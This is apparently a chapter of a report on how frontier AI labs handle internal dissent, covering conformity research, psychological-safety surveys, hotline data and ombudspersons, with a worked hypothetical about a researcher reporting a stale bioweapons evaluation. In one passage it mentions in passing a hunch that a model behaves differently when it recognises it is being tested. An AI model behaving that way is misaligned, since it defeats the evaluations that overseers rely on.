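People who identify strongly with a group usually follow its norms more closely than others do. The psychologist Dominic Packer's normative conflict model predicts that they will still speak against a norm if they think it is harming the group. Four studies in *Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) supported this prediction. Strongly identified members were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm their group, but not after thinking about how the same norm could harm individuals.

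Some of this research measured what people said to others rather than what they privately believed. In Packer's *The interactive influence of conscientiousness and openness to experience on dissent* (2010), students at Ohio State University read about their campus's drinking culture, then joined what they thought was an online chat with three fellow students. The experimenter had written the others' comments, all positive about alcohol, and about a third of the 33 participants openly disagreed. *Loyal rebels?* (2017) extended the model to working adults. Those who identified with their employer were more likely to break its rules for the organisation's benefit, but only if conflict with those rules caused them discomfort.

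The two findings are compatible, because the most devoted members may object when they see the group going wrong, and the others may resent them for it. *Redefining Loyalty* (Loustau and Young, 2026) found this mismatch when it compared 89 Republicans who supported Kamala Harris in the 2024 US presidential election with 340 who supported Donald Trump. The Trump supporters rated the Harris supporters as less loyal to the party, and more likely to defect, than the Harris supporters rated themselves. Voting for the other party's candidate is closer to joining a rival lab than to questioning a test, so questioning a test might divide colleagues less.

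### When a company believes it must win

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, thought groupthink affected how AI companies saw their own role. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports his view that both majority opinion and people's incentives shape what seems reasonable inside a company. He was therefore not surprised that the companies had come to think humanity would benefit if they won the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most economically valuable work. In his words, "that's the conclusion that is incentivized".

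If one lab really is more careful than its rivals, the world may well be safer with that lab in front, and its staff can sincerely believe so, even though the conclusion is convenient for them. But this belief makes objections harder to defend. A two-week delay costs an ordinary software company money, but at a lab whose staff expect a careless rival to get there first, a colleague can describe the same delay as a danger to everyone. Ana would then have to show that rerunning the test is worth more than two weeks of lead, which she can't do, because nobody knows what either is worth. Colleagues could give the same reply at every later launch.

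The normative conflict model suggests that devotion to the mission could also help a committed employee speak up. Packer and Chasteen's results suggest a simple experiment in which managers ask everyone before a launch how the release might harm the mission. On this theory, the most committed staff would raise fewer concerns if asked about their personal reservations instead. Nobody appears to have tested this at an AI lab, and staff would soon stop answering if managers ignored their answers.

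A safety researcher may be loyal to the company, her own team, the wider field of AI safety or humanity as a whole. Loustau and Young cite earlier work showing that people whose loyalties conflict tend to follow whichever is most on their mind. They also cite findings that groups are harsher on dissenters when the dissenters look selfish or when the group feels insecure about its standing. A lab that thinks it is falling behind would be insecure in this way, so its staff may find it hardest to object just when the company is most tempted to cut corners.

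### The staff letter of November 2023

When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, the staff demanded his return in a letter. According to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, the vast majority threatened to quit if he didn't return. He was back within five days, and most of the old board then left.

The letter was a very effective act of collective dissent against the board. It combined voice with a credible threat of exit, as Hirschman would have recommended. But it may also have put pressure to conform on colleagues who thought the board was right, as the majority did to subjects in Asch's experiments.

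Employees could have signed for several reasons. Many presumably wanted Altman back or feared that the company would collapse. Platformer emphasised that they preferred to work for something like a conventional start-up, whose prospects would make their equity worth millions of dollars. Others may have signed because nearly everyone around them had.

To estimate roughly how much conformity could explain, suppose that only 60 of every 100 employees (an invented figure) really wanted to sign, and that the other 40 gave way as often as Asch's subjects did on a single trial. About 15 of them would have signed too, for a total of 75. For 90 to sign, three-quarters of the reluctant employees would have had to give way. This is possible, since their jobs and savings were at stake, whereas Asch's students risked only embarrassment. But it seems more likely that most signers meant it and that pressure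 added to an existing majority.

A secret ballot would have answered the question better than asking signers afterwards. All of Asch's subjects who went along with the group underestimated how often they had done so. Signers might also have reasons to exaggerate the pressure if they later fell out with the company, or to play it down if they stayed.

Whatever the signers' motives, an employee who might have wondered how many colleagues shared her misgivings about Altman now knew from the letter that nearly everyone had sided with him, at least in public. For Kokotajlo, the removal of three board members who had focused on AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal".

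### Dissent treated as disloyalty

Kokotajlo told Goldman that people mainly concerned with AGI safety were becoming "increasingly marginalized" at OpenAI. He said there was a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research on AGI risks, and that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was fit to publish. By his count, only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained by August 2024, which left them with fewer potential allies in meetings. He thought the rest had been "individually giving up" rather than leaving together.

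This is one former employee's view, and he had already lost confidence in the company. He also does not describe an accusation of disloyalty. Managers can sideline a group because they think its worries are exaggerated, as several prominent AI researchers thought at the time, without considering its members disloyal. Being sidelined for this reason may affect people in much the same way, but a lab would have to address it differently.

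Other accounts are more favourable, including parts of Kokotajlo's own. He said that friends of his were still working on AGI safety at OpenAI, and that some members of a disbanded safety team had moved to teams where they could continue similar work. To Platformer, most employees seemed content in June 2024. OpenAI called rigorous debate about the technology "crucial", though a company would be expected to say that whether or not its staff could debate freely.

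These accounts concern OpenAI. Two of the 13 signers of that month's Right to Warn letter had worked at Google DeepMind, far too few to show how that company treats dissent. Anthropic's staff may share the belief that their lab needs to be in front, but that alone doesn't show how they treat a colleague who questions it.

The clearest published example of someone treating dissent as a breach of loyalty came from a colleague rather than an executive. Joshua Achiam, a research scientist at OpenAI, argued that safety work depends on people keeping one another's confidences and called the Right to Warn letter "a massive crack in that foundation", according to TIME.

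He had a point, because safety teams need to see embarrassing results early, and a product team will share less if it expects those results to reach the press. That would hurt researchers who had leaked nothing, including people like Ana who only want a test rerun. But as TIME observed, the argument depends partly on OpenAI's leaders behaving responsibly. William Saunders, a former safety researcher there who signed the letter, believed that Altman was "very uncomfortable with oversight and accountability". An employee who shares that view can't simply rely on the leadership to handle concerns privately.

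Achiam objected to going public with a concern. That objection gives colleagues no reason to resent someone who raises the same concern at a launch review or in an internal channel, where confidential information stays inside the company. Colleagues who resent it anyway have some reason other than protecting confidentiality.

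## Surveys of psychological safety and silence

Experiments can show that a unanimous group makes people hold back, but not how many employees at a real company do so. Researchers mostly find that out by asking employees. Much of this survey research relies on a short questionnaire that Amy Edmondson tested at a manufacturing company in the 1990s.

### Seven statements about a team

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, studied 51 teams at one company. Members rated from one to seven how accurately each of seven statements described their team. Four were favourable: members can bring up tough problems, it is safe to take a risk, nobody would deliberately undermine a colleague's efforts, and the team values each person's skills. The other three were unfavourable: the team holds mistakes against people, it sometimes rejects people for being different,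 and members find it hard to ask one another for help. Edmondson reversed the scores for these three.

Teams that scored higher on psychological safety did more of what Edmondson called learning behaviour, such as asking for feedback and talking about errors, and teams that did more of this also performed better. A team's confidence in its own ability had no separate link to learning once she took psychological safety into account, so confidence probably doesn't explain why safer teams learned more. But good performance may partly have led to psychological safety, since people on a successful team have fewer failures to blame on each other.

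Edmondson distinguished psychological safety from cohesion, which can suppress disagreement, and from permissiveness. A research team whose members are good friends and never criticise each other's work could therefore score low on psychological safety.

A team's score is the average of its members' answers, so it can hide one member's low answer. If four members of a five-person evaluation team give a 6 and the fifth gives a 2, the team still scores 5.2, although the fifth member may be the only one who has noticed that the bioweapons test used an outdated version of the model. The survey statements also concern only the team. A researcher who would tell four colleagues about the test might not tell the vice-president in charge of the launch. The wording could also cause confusion at an AI lab, because "safe to take a risk" may sound odd to people whose job is to stop the company from taking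 risks.

### Why better hospital units reported more errors

A few years earlier, Edmondson had studied medication errors in eight hospital units. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reported that units whose members thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit had higher rates of detected errors, although Edmondson had expected better-led units to make fewer errors. According to CIO Insight's *Forgive and Remember*, the best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst.

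To find out why, Edmondson had a second researcher interview and observe the staff, without telling him what she had found or suspected. In the two units that reported the most errors, nurses described mistakes as natural and normal to document. One explained that because the drugs are toxic, "you are never afraid to tell the nurse manager". Edmondson concluded that the number of detected errors depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. She also concluded that their willingness may matter more when errors have serious consequences.

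Eight units is a tiny sample, and the better units may have differed in other ways, such as how ill their patients were. The problem she identified is a matter of arithmetic, however, and doesn't depend on the sample:

reports = problems noticed × share of those problems that people report

If a lab's safety staff file 12 reports in a year, they may have noticed 15 problems and reported 80% of them, or noticed 120 and reported 10%. The number of reports alone therefore doesn't show whether a lab is careful and its staff speak openly, or whether it is careless and they are afraid to. If reports double after a new executive arrives, staff could be more willing to report problems, or there could be more problems to report.

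To get an independent count of problems, a lab could ask outsiders to check 50 past evaluations for mistakes, such as using the wrong model version, and then see how many of those mistakes staff had raised at the time. If staff had raised 16 of 20 mistakes, the lab would have reason to trust a low number of reports, but not if they had raised only two. This check works only for problems that leave a trace in the records, so it would miss a researcher's unspoken hunch that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

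### The wider evidence, and Google's teams

In *Psychological Safety*, Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017) combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 individuals and nearly 5,000 groups. People who felt safer tended to learn more, share more information and perform better. The link with performance held after accounting for how well people got on with their leaders and how engaged they were in their work.

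An evidence summary in State of Michigan's *Questions about Psychological Safety Answered* found most of the expected relationships, but many were only moderate in strength. The summary put the chance that something else explained the results at 20%. A moderate correlation of 0.4 between safety and performance, for example, would account for only 16% of the differences in performance. In much of this research, the same people also rate both safety and performance at the same time. Someone in a good mood may rate the team as both safe and effective, which makes the link look stronger than it is.

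A later meta-analysis, *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021), found that voice and silence are not simply opposites. How much people spoke up depended more on whether they thought they had influence, while how much they withheld depended more on psychological safety. Someone can offer ten suggestions a month and still hide the one concern that might anger the boss, so a lab that counts how often people speak in meetings could easily miss the concerns they withhold.

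The best-known evidence from a technology company is Google's Project Aristotle. Google compared 180 of its engineering and sales teams, using interviews, questionnaires and ratings of each team's effectiveness. It concluded that psychological safety was the most important feature of a team, ahead of dependability, clear roles, and whether members found their work meaningful and thought it made a difference.

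The project made psychological safety famous among managers, but it deserves less weight than its fame suggests. Google announced the conclusions without publishing the data or a full account of the methods, so outsiders cannot check how large the effect was. Google says it examined more than 250 attributes of these teams. Even if none of them mattered, about a dozen would pass the usual 5% test for statistical significance by chance. Psychological safety is probably not a fluke, since Edmondson's work had predicted the result. But the project studied what makes a team effective, not whether an engineer could stop a launch, so it provides little evidence about how Google DeepMind treats a safety researcher who objects.

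### How managers rate people who speak up

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 34 recalled keeping an important concern from a boss at least once. Other research suggests that their fears for their reputations had some basis.

Burris (2012), in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up*, compared employees who challenged existing practices with employees who spoke up in support of them. In one field study and two experiments, managers rated the challengers as worse performers and were less likely to back their ideas. Managers also saw the challengers as less loyal and more threatening.

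A manager in this position may sincerely come to think that a researcher who keeps asking for tests to be rerun is difficult, and mark her down for poor collaboration without meaning to punish her. OpenAI's exemption for honest performance management would probably cover this, although the effect on her pay would be the same as if the manager had retaliated deliberately.

Speaking up can also help a career, depending on who speaks and what they say. *The Social Consequences of Voice* (McClean, Martin and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of cadet teams at the US Military Academy and an experiment with working adults. Men who offered ideas for improvement gained status and were more likely to emerge as leaders. Women who did the same gained much less, and people who pointed out problems did not gain status. Reporting an outdated test is pointing out a problem, so the researcher might do better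 to propose a rule that every launch uses results from the final model, and give the stale result as the reason. This is decent tactical advice, but a company where people need it has a problem, and some concerns can't be framed as ideas for improvement.

### Can a team feel too safe?

Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli found in *The Limits of Psychological Safety* (2023) that performance on routine tasks rose with psychological safety up to a point and then fell. The decline was weaker where team members held one another accountable for results. A plausible explanation is that people who never worry about mistakes take less care over routine work.

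Parts of safety testing, such as checking which version of a model a team tested, require care rather than creativity. A lab would not want people to feel relaxed about making mistakes in this work, but it would want them to admit a mistake as soon as they noticed it. A manager can encourage both by thanking the person who reports the mistake and then insisting that the team repeat the test before launch.

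More worryingly, psychological safety may also encourage misconduct. *Thick as Thieves* (Pearsall and Ellis, 2011), a study of cheating in 126 teams, found more unethical behaviour in teams whose members judged actions by their consequences rather than by rules. This tendency was stronger when the team felt safe. Proposing something improper is also an interpersonal risk, and a safe team makes that risk easier to take.

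Many people at AI labs think carefully about consequences, and some believe the world will be better off if their own lab stays ahead. On a team of such people with high psychological safety, someone might feel free to suggest skipping a test for the greater good. This is a reason for labs to keep firm rules about testing and to have someone outside the team check that the team followed them, even when everyone on it reports feeling safe. It does not justify making people afraid to speak.

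### What lab staff have told outsiders

Almost none of the research above involved frontier AI developers, and the evidence on their staff is much thinner.

In March 2024 the company Gladstone AI published a report on AI risks that the US State Department had commissioned. Gladstone spoke to more than 200 experts for the report, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, according to *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024). One employee thought their lab had a lax approach to safety because it did not want to slow down. Another worried that their lab could not contain an AGI it expected to build soon. A person with direct knowledge of one lab's practices judged that the lab was gaming its safety evaluations. Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said that many of these people expected to lose their influence over later decisions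 if they blew the whistle publicly.

These interviews show that people at some labs had serious private concerns, but not how common those concerns were. The 200 people interviewed included experts from outside the labs, and there is no response rate to show how many others declined to talk. Harris described the project as a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe, and researchers who were content with their lab had much less reason to seek it out. The interviews also don't establish whether the worried employees had already told their managers, so it is unclear whether they had stayed silent.

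The whistleblower charity AIWI came closer to asking the right questions in its survey of insiders. Its founder, Karl Koch, explained the method in an August 2025 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. AIWI circulated a separate link for each company through its own network, then added a public call for responses. It did not collect names or contact details.

About 55% of respondents worked at a company that claimed to have an internal reporting policy but did not know the policy existed. The vast majority had received no training on it. Some were unsure whether they could take a concern to the board. About half had little confidence that they could judge whether something was a serious risk, and none was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it. AIWI has provided quotations about trust in the companies' own channels and a general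 finding that staff suspect a report would be ineffective "or even a trap", but it has not given a percentage.

The headline figures are hard to interpret because AIWI does not appear to have published how many people answered. If 20 did, then 55% is 11 people. The response rate can't be calculated either, since the link spread through personal networks and a public call, and nobody knows how many people saw it. People in a whistleblower charity's network may be unusually worried about their employer, but they should also know more than most about reporting channels, so if anything, ignorance of those channels among all staff may have been higher than the survey found. The figures also predate California's requirement that large developers run anonymous channels and Anthropic's publication of its policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

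AIWI has since designed a more careful survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it. It is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. AIWI screens out impostors through its recruitment routes and some trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and it checks for contradictory answers afterwards. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer.

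AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be out yet. The report will not compare companies, which may encourage loyal employees to take part but means readers won't learn whether it is safer to speak up at one lab than another. The privacy promises could also be clearer. AIWI advertises "no metadata collection", yet says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This monitoring may be harmless, but a nervous engineer who reads both statements might decide not to take part.

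*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of "AI workers" said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% said they had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

The 82% figure is not a reliable estimate for OpenAI or Anthropic. "AI workers" could include anyone from a frontier researcher to a programmer adding a chatbot to a shop's website, and without knowing how the agency recruited respondents, or what share of those it approached replied, we can't tell whom they represent. The question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, not just safety, so an engineer who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales demo would count. Nor is the figure unusually high. In much older interviews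 by Milliken and colleagues, 85% of ordinary employees recalled keeping quiet at least once. Most employees have done so at some point, so a question about whether it ever happened is likely to produce a high number.

Academic research on this topic has so far studied engineers beyond those in AI labs. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes doctoral research which found that workplace culture keeps engineers from acting on risks they recognise. The researchers plan to test this finding in a larger survey of engineers in general.

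Journalists have sometimes reached more insiders than researchers have. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who thought that the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Their fears deserve attention, but reporters look for people with something alarming to say, and these sources are a very small share of the two companies' thousands of employees.

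### The survey that no lab has published

A good survey would cover everyone at a lab, including contractors. An independent body would run it at least once a year, keep the answers anonymous and publish the results. No frontier lab appears to have released such a survey, although AIWI lists anonymous staff surveys among the evidence companies should publish about their reporting systems.

The nearest substitute for a staff survey is the questionnaire behind the Future of Life Institute's safety grades. For the July 2026 edition, the institute asked companies 16 questions about whistleblowing, but the companies answered, not their staff. A compliance department can confirm that a reporting channel exists but is badly placed to say whether people are afraid to use it.

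Labs may well have better unpublished figures. Most large technology companies survey their staff, and the EU's code of practice encourages anonymous surveys about raising concerns but does not require companies to publish the results.

Such a survey would need a high response rate above all. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, and 20% of those who reply say that they kept quiet about a serious safety concern in the past year. Even if they all answered honestly, the true share across the lab would depend on the people who did not reply:

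| Staff who reply | Of whom kept quiet | Lowest possible share of all staff | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 60 | 6% | 76% |
| 600 | 120 | 12% | 52% |
| 900 | 180 | 18% | 28% |

Researchers could learn almost nothing about the lab as a whole from 300 survey replies, because the people who didn't respond might be mostly contented or mostly frightened. Koch estimated that only a few thousand people worldwide are positioned to see the gravest risks from AI, so it should be practical to invite all of them.

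Surveys would measure silence better if they asked employees whether they had noticed a serious safety problem in the past six months, whether they told anyone who could act on it, and what happened next. If the question is "Do you feel comfortable raising concerns?", people who have never had a concern are likely to say yes out of politeness. If 100 people noticed a problem and 30 told nobody, the lab would have a 30% rate of silence that it could try to reduce. Repeating the questions would also show whether silence rose after a well-known critic left, which outsiders can now only guess.

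Anonymity limits how much detail a lab could publish. Results for a biological risk team of five would expose its members, so the published results would have to combine small teams into larger groups, which could hide one bad manager. An independent body could review each team's results and tell the board about a problem without naming anyone. The lab should avoid tying managers' bonuses to the scores, since that would give them a reason to pressure their staff before the next survey.

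A company may object if outsiders run such a survey without its help. According to Transformer, AIWI received a cease-and-desist letter after asking an AI company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

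## What records from anonymous hotlines show

Surveys depend on what people choose to tell a stranger. A reporting line also leaves records of what employees reported, how long the company took to respond and what investigators concluded. Ordinary companies have millions of these records, and researchers have analysed some of them.

### From the web form to a closed case

*The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), a field test of nearly 250 large US companies, found that more than 90% hired an outside vendor to run their reporting line.

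An employee fills in a web form or phones an operator who types up the account. Web forms often include questions about where and when something happened, how often, how serious it was and who else knew. The platform then gives the employee a case number and a password, so the employee doesn't have to provide an email address. The vendor stores the report and passes it to the person the company has chosen to read it, such as a compliance officer or, for breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer. That person can post questions on the platform, and the employee can log in to answer them without giving a name. The investigator then records whether the evidence supported the allegation and closes the case.

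The company can reach an anonymous employee only if they log in again. NAVEX, the vendor that runs Anthropic's anonymous channel, reports in its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* that employees at its typical client returned to only 31% of anonymous cases in 2025. An investigator who asks which version of a model the team tested may well get no answer.

The vendor holds the data, but the employer is its customer. NAVEX also uses its clients' records, with identifying details removed, for an annual benchmark.

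Soltes sent each company four enquiries, about accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination. At a fifth of the companies he met at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line or a link to the wrong page, but more than 90% responded promptly.

A company may reply promptly to a hotline report without investigating it properly. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, who admitted that before 2014 nobody there had adequately investigated hotline reports of fraud. ADT had received more than seven calls over two years about a scheme that cost it over $100,000.

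Even companies that act on a report usually don't tell the person who made it what they did, to protect privacy and reduce the risk of lawsuits. This secrecy does some harm, because employees who expect reports to change nothing will seldom hear of one that did.

### Companies that use their hotlines more

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, the largest study of hotline records, accounting professors Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. They found that companies with more active systems had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits.

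In an earlier article based on 1.2 million NAVEX records, Stubben and Welch (2018) measured activity by how many reports employees filed, how much information each report contained, and how often managers opened and reviewed the reports. They then compared companies one standard deviation apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and the 84th company out of 100. The more active company had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

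If companies received more reports mainly because they had more wrongdoing, busier hotlines should have preceded more lawsuits. They did not, so the study is good evidence against treating many reports as a bad sign in itself.

This is much weaker evidence that hotlines prevent lawsuits. Managers who read reports carefully probably also keep better accounts and deal with harassment sooner, and they might have faced fewer lawsuits without a hotline. One of the three measures counts how often managers read the reports, so it partly measures good management. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), a summary by the two professors, adds that companies that used their systems actively tended to be older and more profitable, and that companies with weaker corporate governance used theirs less. Fast-growing companies also used theirs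 less, which may be relevant to AI labs.

A company could test the effect by introducing a hotline in a randomly chosen half of its offices. The closest to such a test is a laboratory experiment by Krügel and Uhl (2023), in *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire*. They put people in groups of three for ten rounds. In each round, a participant could take a safe €1 or try for €1.50, but each attempt carried a 0.3% risk of wiping out everything the group had earned. In some groups, the others could pay ten cents to report anyone who took the risk. Anyone they reported lost the 50-cent bonus half the time.

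Almost nobody reported anyone, and people took the risky option more often than in groups without a reporting system. The incentives help explain this, because even someone certain that the others would report them could expect €1.25, more than the €1 from the safe option. When Krügel and Uhl made punishment severe and certain, people did report, and misconduct fell sharply. A lab that opens a reporting line but tolerates breaches of its safety framework could therefore do worse than one with no line, though a game played for small sums is weak evidence about a company.

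### The benchmarks, and who publishes them

NAVEX, which sells hotlines, publishes the most widely used figures. The Australian corporate regulator ASIC (2025) offers a useful comparison, although it did not verify the answers it received from 134 companies.

| | NAVEX clients, 2025 | Australian companies, year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 4,052 | 134 |
| Reports per 100 employees (median) | 1.65 | 0.22 |
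| Anonymous share | 55% | Over half |
| Share that investigators confirmed | 50% of named reports, 34% of anonymous ones | 24% on average |
| Time to finish a case | 28 days (median) | 49 days (average) |

Much of the gap in report rates comes from what NAVEX and ASIC each counted. NAVEX includes concerns that employees raised by email or in person if the client logged them. Clients that recorded only web and phone reports had a median of 1.06 reports per 100 employees, compared with 2.36 for those that recorded reports from every channel. NAVEX also excludes organisations with fewer than ten reports a year, which removes the least-used hotlines. A lab with 500 staff and a typical reporting rate would receive about eight reports a year and be excluded. ASIC kept companies with no reports, which made up 22% of its sample.

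A second vendor's figures agree on anonymity. Safecall (2026) found that 56% of its clients' reports were anonymous and 71% came through the web.

Investigators confirm a smaller share of anonymous reports than of named ones, but this could happen even if anonymous reporters are equally honest. Investigators can't easily question them, and people report some subjects anonymously more often than others. Among NAVEX clients, 8% of data-privacy reports were anonymous, and investigators confirmed 74% of privacy allegations. For discrimination, 40% of reports were anonymous and investigators confirmed 32% of allegations, perhaps because discrimination is harder to prove.

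NAVEX's method also makes anonymous reporting look more successful than it is, because it excludes cases with insufficient information. If a lab received 20 anonymous reports, set aside eight as too vague and confirmed four of the other 12, the method would give a rate of 33%, although the lab had confirmed only 20% of the reports it received.

### Retaliation after a report

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), a US non-profit, surveys employees around the world. In its 2023 survey, 46% of those who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, the same share as in 2020, according to Jaeger. ECI (2023) also found that just over half of employees agreed they could speak up without fear of retaliation.

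These are people's own judgements. ECI (2021) describes its measure as the retaliation that employees "perceived", so it would include someone who wrongly believed they missed a promotion because of retaliation, and leave out someone who never noticed that their manager had stopped recommending them for good projects.

The consultancy EY found a lower figure among employees in general, 16% of whom had faced retaliation for reporting or seen someone else face it. Most of the employees surveyed had probably never reported anything. Among board members, four in ten had faced or seen retaliation, and 43% had kept a concern about misconduct to themselves in the previous two years, compared with 19% of employees. Board members evidently don't find it easy to speak up, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on a lab's directors to challenge its executives.

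Few complaints of retaliation seem to reach hotlines. Only 1.2% of the reports in NAVEX's data alleged retaliation, and investigators confirmed 16% of those allegations. Employees punished for speaking up have little reason to trust their company's hotline, and a manager's motive is hard to prove.

### Eight people who knew

Suppose that Ana, the researcher with doubts about the outdated bioweapons test, works at a lab with 4,000 employees. Eight people know that the team tested an older version of the model, and three of them, including Ana, have already objected to the manager. Ana then files an anonymous report, and the manager hears about it when compliance staff start asking questions.

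The subject of the report has already cut the number of possible authors from 4,000 to eight. If the manager thought all eight equally likely, he would put the chance that Ana wrote it at 12.5%. He will probably suspect the objectors more. If he thinks each of them is five times as likely to have written the report as each of the five who kept quiet, the calculation is:

chance that Ana wrote it = 5 ÷ (3 × 5 + 5 × 1) = 25%

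Even if he ruled out everyone who had kept quiet, there would be only a one-in-three chance that Ana made the report. The other two objectors make her harder to identify, but he now suspects them as much as he suspects her. A colleague who had never objected would face only a 5% chance, so Ana gave up some of her anonymity by objecting openly first.

Ana can change these odds, but doing so usually hampers the investigation somewhat. The numbers of possible authors below are invented, and the manager still thinks objectors are five times as likely to report.

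| What Ana does | Possible authors | Chance that Ana is an author | Effect on the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports everything about the test now | 8, including 3 objectors | 25% | Staff can check the right test within minutes |
| Adds a remark she heard in a meeting with one colleague, who never objected | 2, including 1 objector | 83% | Investigators learn more about who knew |
| Writes only that one of the launch results is out of date | 30, including 3 objectors | 12% | They must check every result, or may close the case as too vague |
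| Waits until more people have read the launch documents | 40, including 3 objectors | 10% | The model is probably already out |
| Files a joint report with one of the other seven | 8, including 3 objectors | 47% | They have two accounts to compare |

The figure for the joint report comes from listing all 28 possible pairs and giving each a weight of 25 if it includes two objectors, 5 if it includes one and 1 if it includes none. Ana is easier to identify as one of two authors, but the manager would find it harder to dismiss two people as one difficult employee. Two separate anonymous reports might not have that effect because, as Krügel and Uhl point out, a company can't tell whether truly anonymous reports came from different people or from the same one.

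Ana could also tell someone outside the group of eight and let that person report the concern. Welch reported in Security Magazine that managers were 47.7% more likely to confirm second-hand reports than first-hand ones. He attributes this to people checking a story before passing it on, while some first-hand reports are frivolous or personal. But a second-hand reporter may be unable to answer technical questions, and Ana would have to trust that person.

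Two-way messages can also help identify the author. If an investigator asks how the author knows about the test, an honest answer could narrow the possible authors from eight to two. The investigator would do better to request the records of every test in the launch documents, which would reveal the mistake without drawing attention to the people who knew about it.

### A normal year at a lab of 4,000 people

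Ana's lab would receive 66 reports a year at NAVEX's median rate and about nine at the Australian median. Among NAVEX clients alone, the middle 80% had rates that would produce between 12 and 544 reports a year at a company of this size.

Few of those reports would concern anything like a flawed evaluation. About half of reports to NAVEX clients are about workplace conduct, and only 0.7% are about product quality and safety. At that rate, a lab receiving 66 reports a year would get one about product quality or safety roughly every two years. A lab whose staff work on dangerous capabilities should expect more, but nobody has the data to say how many more. The benchmark is even less useful for a channel that accepts only reports of broken safety commitments, where a year without reports could be normal.

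Since no frontier lab appears to publish its own counts or outcomes, outsiders can't make even this rough comparison.

If a lab did publish a low number, readers could easily misinterpret it. Six of the Australian companies with no reports had more than 2,500 employees. ASIC accepts that managers at such companies may settle problems early, but advises the companies to check whether staff know about the reporting system and trust it. Compliance officers told Stubben and Welch that many leadership teams had a stated goal of zero reports, which a company can reach by not telling staff about the hotline.

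Training alone can greatly increase the number of reports a hotline receives. Among Australian companies with at least 5,000 employees, those that trained staff regularly received a median of 0.45 reports per 100 employees, while those that gave no training received 0.05. The companies that trained staff are unlikely to have had nine times as much wrongdoing. They may differ in other ways, and few companies gave no training, but a lab that starts teaching staff about its hotline should expect more reports even if its conduct hasn't changed.

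A high number isn't automatically good news either, since it could mean that managers ignore concerns until someone makes a formal complaint.

Fast investigations are also ambiguous. The Australian companies that took less than three weeks on average confirmed only 15% of reports, while slower groups confirmed between 26% and 33%. The fast group had only four companies, but a short average could mean that investigators give up early. NAVEX also warns that some cases its clients close on the first day have only been moved to another department.

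The figures that AIWI wants labs to publish would be easier to interpret if they included how many reports each lab set aside as too vague and what it changed in response to reports. A lab could also compare departures among people who reported under their own names with departures among similar colleagues who had not reported. That comparison would leave out anonymous reporters, because the lab doesn't know who they are.

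## Ombudspersons and speak-up guardians

A reporting line is little help to an employee who hasn't decided whether there is anything to report. An ombudsperson can first discuss the problem with them in confidence, and a speak-up guardian can also press managers for a response. No frontier AI developer appears to have announced having either, so the evidence comes mainly from England's National Health Service (NHS) and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC also requires its managers to answer a formal objection in writing, which neither an ombudsperson nor a guardian can make them do.

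### What an ombudsperson can and cannot do

The International Ombuds Association's *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community January 2026* (2026) describes the ombudsperson's role as independent, impartial, informal and confidential. An independent ombudsperson works outside the management line, reports to the highest authority possible and controls the office's own staff and budget. An impartial ombudsperson can insist on a fair process but doesn't take sides. Because the role is informal, conversations are off the record, and the ombudsperson doesn't investigate, rule on disputes or take part in discipline. The ombudsperson keeps both the names of people who ask for help and what they say confidential, with no permanent record of either, but may break a confidence if there seems to be an imminent risk of serious harm.

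Ana, who found the outdated bioweapons test, could talk it through with an ombudsperson before deciding whether to raise it. With her permission, the ombudsperson could also ask the head of evaluations how the team labels its results. A reporting line does not offer either option, because its procedure starts when somebody files a report.

An ombudsperson may also notice patterns. People from three teams might each mention a rushed test without thinking it worth reporting. The ombudsperson can still warn executives that testing is rushed, as long as the warning doesn't reveal who talked.

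But the ombudsperson can't order a new test or officially establish which version the team used. Telling an ombudsperson also doesn't count as telling the company, because the association's standards bar the office from accepting complaints on the employer's behalf. If Ana told only the ombudsperson and the launch documents turned out to be misleading, the company could still claim it had made an honest mistake.

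The exception for serious harm would be hard to apply at an AI lab. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon could cause serious harm, but experts may disagree about whether the risk is imminent, and the ombudsperson is unlikely to have the expertise to judge. Ana would be wise to ask how the ombudsperson interprets the exception before she describes the test.

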